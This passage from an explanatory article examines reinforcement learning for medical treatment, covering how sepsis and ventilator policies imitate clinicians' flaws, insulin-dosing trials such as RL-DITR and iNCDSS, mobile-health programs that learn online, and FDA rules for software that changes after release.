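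The missing reason for a treatment can be much more obvious than a patient's appearance. OGSRL describes each patient with 13 variables, which the researchers chose mainly for their correlation with organ failure. The variables don't include blood pressure, although low blood pressure is the main reason for giving vasopressors. A policy that can't distinguish a patient in shock from one with normal pressure will attribute some of the effects of shock to the vasopressor.

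Doctors also withdraw treatment from some dying patients, and a program that can't recognise those cases can learn to withdraw it from similar patients who want to be saved. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), a medical informatics conference paper, calls this *toxic mimicry*. It argues that two standard measures, the average error against doctors' doses and fitted Q-evaluation, can't detect the problem because they assess only imitation. A clone that copied every withdrawal perfectly would have no error against the doctors' doses.

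### Unequal care and missing patients

If doctors treat some groups of patients worse than others, a model that imitates them accurately will do the same. SRL-RNN's inputs included each patient's religion, language, marital status and ethnicity, along with age, sex, height and weight. Adding these details slightly increased the overlap between its prescriptions and the doctors', from 0.403 to 0.409. Much of this increase may reflect good medicine, since the right dose can depend on age and weight. But if doctors give less pain relief to patients who don't speak their language, the imitation loss equally rewards the model for copying that.

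Removing those details from the input wouldn't solve this. Other variables can reveal a patient's group, and if one group routinely gets treatment late, the late doses still count as correct answers in the data. The outcomes could expose the problem, but only if the program can separate the effect of late treatment from other differences between the groups.

Some patients never enter the training data. The AI Clinician study had to exclude many hospitals from its second database, regardless of their quality of care, because they didn't record the changing rates of infusion pumps. The SRL-RNN study removed admissions with more than ten missing variables and kept only the 1,000 most common of 4,127 drugs, so the program could never recommend the others. The arthritis study required at least two years of follow-up, which excluded patients who died or left the registry sooner.

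Each of these decisions is reasonable if the aim is clean data, but together they favour patients whose treatment was ordinary and well documented. A policy trained on the resulting data is least reliable for everyone else, and an evaluation on held-out records won't show this, because the same rules excluded the same kinds of patient from the test. A hospital also can't count on refinement to repair the gap later, as the experiments with simulated conversations found.

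### Measurements from after the decision

Most sepsis studies describe a patient by averaging measurements over four hours. If a study pairs that average with the dose given in the same four hours, the program's input can include the effect of a drug it has not yet chosen. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 mmHg for an hour, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 75 for the next three hours. The average is 70. A clone trained on this block learns to give vasopressors at a pressure of 70, and may have few examples of what to do at 55.

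SRL-RNN is especially prone to this error because it averages measurements over a whole day and predicts that day's prescriptions. Pairing each dose with measurements from the previous block of time avoids the error, but the program then lacks information about what happened just before the doctor acted, as in the glucose records described earlier. *Off by a Beat*, by Tang, Yao and colleagues, which Frost and colleagues cite, addresses this subject for sepsis.

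Shorter blocks reduce both errors. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) tested how block length affects cloning, training and evaluation. Blocks of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall when the behaviour policy used for comparison stayed fixed, though the pattern changed with other aspects of the set-up. These results are also off-policy estimates, which shorter blocks make harder in one respect, because a day contains 24 one-hour decisions but only six four-hour ones. If the policy and the doctors agreed on 80% of decisions in both cases, they would agree on the whole day for 26% of patients with four-hour blocks and 0.5% with one-hour blocks. Agreement on each decision is probably higher with short blocks, because doctors often leave a dose unchanged, so the real drop should be smaller.

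### VentPilot's ventilator-free days

The same difficulties apply to VentPilot, a system for choosing ventilator settings that a team from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic and other centres published in October 2026. It combines offline reinforcement learning with intensive-care specialists' preferences. The team developed it using data from 3,002 adults and tested it on the records of 283 more in Seoul and 1,011 at Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo, after weighting to make the groups comparable. VentPilot also scored higher than the doctors under fitted Q-evaluation.

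Testing in a second hospital system is a strength, since many policies are tested only on the database that produced them. But Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, explains in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) why the figures don't measure a benefit. Nobody assigned patients to treatment guided by VentPilot. Doctors may have found it easier to give treatment similar to its recommendations to patients who were already recovering, and weighting can correct only for differences that the records contain. The same objection applies to the AI Clinician's finding that patients did best when their doses matched its advice, and to SRL-RNN's very low death rate among patients with similar prescriptions.

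The larger benefit also came from the smaller group, at the hospital where the team did its internal validation. The fall from 5.0 to 3.1 days could be chance, or the system could suit patients and medical practice in Seoul better than those at Mayo. VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for clinical evaluation of the system's safety, usability and effects. Researchers would have to give the advice to doctors for some patients and not others, preferably at random, and compare the outcomes to find out whether it helps.

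## Trials in patients

The review by Frost and colleagues found that few teams have taken that step. A trial's evidence about a supervised start depends on whether the policy learned from clinicians' data beforehand and whether it kept learning from the people it treated. The insulin trial described next tested a policy that had learned from clinicians. Several phone-messaging programs have learned during their trials, but they did not start by imitating clinicians. None of the trials below is known to have tested a policy that did both.

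### How RL-DITR learned to dose insulin

Hospital patients with type 2 diabetes often need insulin, and doctors adjust the doses from day to day. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system that recommends these doses. The researchers trained it on the records of 12,981 inpatients at two Shanghai hospitals, covering 119,941 days of treatment. They divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime, and the policy can recommend between 1 and 40 units of insulin.

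The team first trained a network, the patient model, to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to a dose. In patients held back from training, its predictions for the following day were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L. The target range is 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, so a patient with a predicted glucose of 6.0 mmol/L could easily be at the bottom of the range. To plan a day's treatment, the system simulates the next seven periods, keeps the ten most promising dose sequences at each step, and recommends the sequence with the highest predicted value. This kind of search can favour sequences for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

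Wang and colleagues did not clone the doctors first and refine the clone afterwards. They trained the policy on three losses at once:

L = L_records + ε₁ L_simulated + ε₂ L_imitation

L_imitation measures the difference between the policy's dose and the doctor's. L_records makes a doctor's recorded dose more probable if good glucose readings followed it and less probable if bad ones did. L_simulated does the same for doses that the policy tries on the patient model. The team set both weights, ε₁ and ε₂, to 1. If a doctor gave 12 units and the patient's glucose then fell too low, L_imitation pulls the policy towards 12 units while L_records pushes it away. All the trial and error took place on the patient model, and the doctors' labels influenced the policy throughout training.

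A weakness in the reward makes those labels more important. The reward runs from −1 to 1, and every glucose reading below 3.9 mmol/L gets −1. A reading of 3.8 therefore gets the same penalty as a reading of 2.0, which the trial's rules counted as severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose). Because the reward did not train the policy to avoid deep lows more than slight ones, that protection had to come from the doctors' example or from a doctor at the bedside.

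Before the trial, the team compared RL-DITR with 15 doctors on 226 doses for 40 past patients. Its doses differed from those of an expert panel by 1.18 units on average. The average difference was 1.46 units for doctors with one to three years of experience, 1.27 for those with four to seven, and 0.95 for those with eight or more. The test measured agreement with experts, so a policy that chose a better dose than theirs would have scored worse. In a blinded comparison using patients from another hospital, experts preferred RL-DITR's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time.

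### Sixteen patients without a comparison group

The trial ran from June to October 2022 at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. Sixteen inpatients took part for up to five days each. Doctors chose the initial insulin regimen, and RL-DITR recommended changes from then on. The doctor in charge checked its recommendations twice a day and could reject them, and doctors adopted 90.2% of them.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
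|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose | 11.1 mmol/L | 8.6 mmol/L |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Glucose control improved greatly without more time at low glucose, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia or high glucose with ketosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. But all 16 patients received the system's advice, so the trial can't show how they would have done without it. Mean glucose fell by 2.5 mmol/L with RL-DITR, about the same drop that Wang and colleagues had assumed doctors' own adjustments would produce from a starting level of 11. They made that assumption when planning the trial, based on earlier studies and the hospital's past patients.

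The safety result also offers limited reassurance. If 17% of such patients would have a severe event, there would still be a 5% chance that none of 16 participants had one. The trial also excluded patients with ketoacidosis or planned surgery, and participants ate standard hospital meals. A wrong dose is more dangerous for someone who is acutely ill or who skips a meal at home.

Doctors could refuse the policy's recommendations, so both shaped the patients' treatment, and this record is harder to credit to the policy. The 9.8% of recommendations that doctors didn't adopt may have included the most dangerous ones. In an earlier bedside study of 20 patients, doctors reviewed the system's plans again after working with it for at least two weeks. They were willing to use 77.5% of the plans, a higher share than at the start. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. Trust helps a useful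 system get used, but doctors who accept nearly every plan are also a weaker safeguard against bad ones.

RL-DITR adjusted each patient's dose as new glucose readings came in, using a policy it had already learned. The trial's design describes no retraining of that policy. The trial therefore tested a policy trained partly on doctors' labels, under a doctor's control, before any refinement on patients. It provides no evidence about whether those labels would continue to influence the policy once it began to learn from the patients it treated.

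### A randomised comparison with senior doctors

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) reports a trial of a system called iNCDSS on endocrinology wards at three medical centres. The researchers randomly assigned 149 adults with type 2 diabetes to five days of insulin doses from either iNCDSS (75 patients) or senior endocrinologists (74 patients).

Patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, or about 39 minutes a day, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided in advance to call iNCDSS *noninferior*, meaning not unacceptably worse, if the confidence interval excluded a loss of 6 points (about 86 minutes a day) or more. The interval's lower limit was a loss of 2.7 points, so iNCDSS met this standard.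 The interval also includes zero, so the trial did not show that iNCDSS was better than the doctors.

Matching senior specialists would be valuable on a ward that has none. But this kind of test can't detect over-caution that the system shares with the senior doctors, since an exact copy of them would pass. It can also miss rare harms. The groups did not differ significantly in adverse events, but if a system doubled the rate of a severe event from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

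The trial's abstract describes iNCDSS only as a system based on artificial intelligence. It doesn't specify whether iNCDSS learned from clinicians' records, used reinforcement learning, or stayed fixed during the trial. The study resembles the RL-DITR trial in length and type of patient, but it was registered separately and began almost nine months earlier, in October 2021. These details don't establish whether one system derives from the other. The result is good evidence that a computer can help dose insulin on a hospital ward, but it can't be counted as evidence for supervised pretraining.

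### Programs that learned from the people they treated

Researchers have let programs learn during trials where a bad choice does little harm. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) presents the protocol for HeartSteps II, which encourages inactive adults to walk. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, which prompts dental patients to brush their teeth. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PEARL, which sends messages about exercise to people who wear a Fitbit. All three programs use forms of the contextual bandit.

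| Program | People it learned from | What it chose | What its designers had beforehand | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps II | About 95 adults, for a year | Whether to suggest a walk, five times a day | Data from an earlier randomised trial | Every night, for each person |
| Oralytics | 79 dental patients, for 70 days | Whether to send a prompt, twice a day | Estimates from a pilot study | Every week, from everyone's data |
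| PEARL | 3,403 Fitbit users, for 60 days | One of six message themes, morning or afternoon, once a day | A pilot used to choose the algorithm | Every week, from everyone's data |

These programs get feedback much sooner than a sepsis policy, for which each patient's result takes 90 days. HeartSteps II counts a person's steps in the half hour after each decision, Oralytics measures how well the person brushes, and PEARL counts steps over the next 24 hours. PEARL could make about 204,000 decisions in two months.

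### How a prior differs from a clinician's label

Oralytics began with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes the likely size of an effect and the uncertainty of that estimate. For a participant who had recently brushed for about 90 seconds and received prompts half of the time, the expected effect of a morning prompt depended on whether the person had opened the app the day before. If not, the prior had an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 17, in units of roughly one second of brushing. If so, the average was 53 and the standard deviation about 58. Under the prior, a prompt therefore had a 50% chance of helping in the first situation and an 82% chance in the second. The program sends prompts more often where they seem more likely to help.

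A clone can give a dose a low probability because the dose is harmful or only because doctors neglect it. A prior on the dose's effect can distinguish these cases, since it represents strong evidence of harm as a negative average with a small spread, and ignorance as a large spread. A program that starts from a prior can therefore explore where the effect is uncertain, whereas a clone explores where doctors happened to vary.

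The data behind the starting point can differ too. The designers of HeartSteps II developed its algorithm from the first HeartSteps trial, which decided by chance when to send an activity suggestion. A doctor may give a drug because a patient looks very ill, but a random draw has no such hidden reason. HeartSteps II also records the probability behind every decision, so an analyst can estimate the effect of a suggestion as:

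effect = average of [ a·y / p − (1 − a)·y / (1 − p) ]

Here a is 1 if the program sent the suggestion and 0 if it didn't, y is the number of steps in the next half hour, and p is the recorded probability of sending it. Off-policy evaluation of doctors' decisions uses similar weights, but the analyst has to estimate p, and those estimates can be very poor for the sickest patients.

A prior's strength is also easy to see and adjust. In the situation where the Oralytics prior assumed no effect, data from about 54 decisions, with prompts sent half the time, would carry as much weight as the prior. Oralytics could therefore have corrected a wrong prior much sooner than the program in Zhang and colleagues' example of misleading old data.

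Randomised data can still come from a different population than the one a new study will treat. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in HeartSteps V2, another version of the walking program. Its designers had data from people in Michigan, but the new study was for people with high blood pressure in Seattle. The activity tracker had also changed, and the old data did not include a measure of how much people used the app. The team built simulated participants from the old data, adjusted for these differences, and used the simulation to choose an algorithm before anyone received its suggestions.

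The larger obstacle in medicine is that someone has to run the randomised study first. Giving vasopressors at random, unlike harmlessly suggesting a walk at random, would repeat the danger that a supervised start is meant to avoid. A hospital could use clinicians' records and clinical rules to exclude doses that no doctor would consider for a patient, then run a trial that randomises among the remaining doses. The results would provide a prior for a learning program restricted to those doses.

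### Safeguards during learning

HeartSteps II uses the equivalent of an action mask. It doesn't suggest a walk if the person's phone is offline, or if they have received another activity suggestion in the past hour, taken more than 250 steps in that hour, or taken more than 2,000 steps in the past two hours. It also limits messages that interrupt long periods of sitting to an average of 2.5 a day. These rules mainly prevent annoyance, which is the most likely harm and may lead people to stop using the app.

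The Oralytics learning service went down for two days in November 2023 and again in January 2024, affecting 23 people the first time and 24 the second. The team had prepared for software failures. Every morning the system made a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, so participants' phones could keep using the last schedule they had received. If the system couldn't make a schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 0.5. It left faulty or missing participant data out of the weekly update.

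A hospital could copy the rule about faulty data, but the other two would be dangerous for insulin dosing. An old schedule would ignore the patient's latest glucose reading, and a coin toss is acceptable only when both options are harmless. A dosing program would instead have to hand control to a clinician or a conservative fixed rule. A good starting policy doesn't remove the need for this fallback, because a broken data feed can make any policy choose the wrong dose. Even with its safeguards, the Oralytics trial lost usable data from seven of its 79 participants because of an engineering fault.

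PEARL tested each week's new model on data held back from training before using it. The program chose from roughly 155 messages, all written or checked by behavioural scientists, so it could not generate a harmful message, though it could still choose a poor one. People could dismiss a message or turn notifications off.

### What the programs learned

Trella and colleagues looked for evidence that Oralytics had learned real effects of its prompts. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation, then checked whether the program's estimates in the real trial stood out from the simulated ones. The program had learned that an evening prompt helps people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that a morning prompt doesn't help people who had brushed almost as well as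 dentists recommend, received more prompts and opened the app. The prior favoured prompting people who had opened the app, so the trial data reversed it in this situation. Another apparent discovery was probably due to chance. Trella and colleagues leave the trial's main health results to a separate analysis.

In the PEARL trial, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 13,463 people to receive no messages, random messages, messages chosen by a fixed rule, or messages chosen by the learning program. The fixed rule used a survey of each person's obstacles to exercise. The table shows how many more daily steps people in the learning group gained than those in each of the other groups.

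| Comparison group | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Fixed rule | 238 | 135 |

All three differences were statistically significant after one month. After two months, only the difference from no messages was still significant. The methods section lists four main comparisons, all at two months, and none of them showed a significant difference. The abstract calls the comparison with no messages prespecified, but it is not one of those four. The results cover only 57% of the people randomised (7,711), partly because many stopped wearing the tracker or didn't wear it enough. Those who kept wearing it may have responded differently from those who didn't.

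Lee and colleagues suggest that the benefit shrank because the program was rewarded only for steps over the next 24 hours, not for keeping people interested for longer. Dosing policies face the same risk when their reward is a quick change in blood pressure or glucose. The amount of exploration may also have mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the program chose at random 20–30% or 70–80% of the time.

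Spruijt-Metz and colleagues argue that data from phones and trackers are too noisy and sparse for a program to learn from them alone, and that theories of behaviour should shape its initial policy. PEARL's fixed rule came from such a theory, yet it did no better than random messages; the two differed by only 12 steps a day. Some of its messages assumed that people had pavements or stairs nearby when they didn't. Starting from expert knowledge is not always better than starting at random, particularly when all the options are mild. The options in sepsis are not mild, so avoiding the worst ones matters even if an expert can't identify the best.

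A policy that learns during a trial also makes the trial harder to interpret. Because PEARL pooled everyone's data, one person's response could change the messages another received. Standard statistical methods assume that participants don't affect one another, and Lee and colleagues warn that some of their results may therefore look more certain than they are. In a trial of a dosing policy that learned this way, different versions would treat the first and last patients. A good average result could hide harm to the first patients, and it would not show how safe the final version was.

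### US rules for software that changes after release

A company that wants its policy to keep learning after release also needs permission for the changes. In the United States, a medical device maker generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law allows an exception for changes the FDA has already approved as part of a *predetermined change control plan*.

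The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

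The previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), applies both to updates that people make and to those that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". It recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the maker can test. The maker will probably need a new application if it departs from the plan's methods, and generally needs one to change the plan itself. The label should tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs.

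The maker of an insulin system might, for example, plan to retrain its policy every three months on data from new patients. The plan would specify the data to use, the tests to run and the results each new version must achieve before release. Retraining that followed the plan would need no further application. The maker would have to assess an increase in the maximum dose under the ordinary rules if the plan didn't mention it. A policy that changed after every patient could in principle have a plan, but its maker would need an automatic test good enough to catch a dangerous update before the next dose.

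Such a test is hard to design for a dosing policy. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of patients would have a severe low, a maker would need about 300 test patients with no such event. PEARL's method of checking each new model on held-out data would not be enough, because the patients in those data received doses chosen by a doctor or an older version of the policy. The maker would have to use off-policy evaluation, a simulator or a new trial, and the first two can miss serious dangers.

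The rules limit gradual drift in one situation. Many makers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan. This resembles measuring KL divergence from the original clone instead of from the policy's latest version. A changed version can become the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

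A change plan also doesn't determine whether a program may explore by deliberately giving patients doses whose effects are uncertain, in order to learn those effects. Unlike retraining on the results of ordinary care, which changes the software, this is an experiment and would still need equipoise and the patients' consent.

RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices* describes research covering 2023 to 2025, which found that most makers of AI-enabled devices had not used these plans. Other countries may adopt similar rules. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies can introduce such plans.
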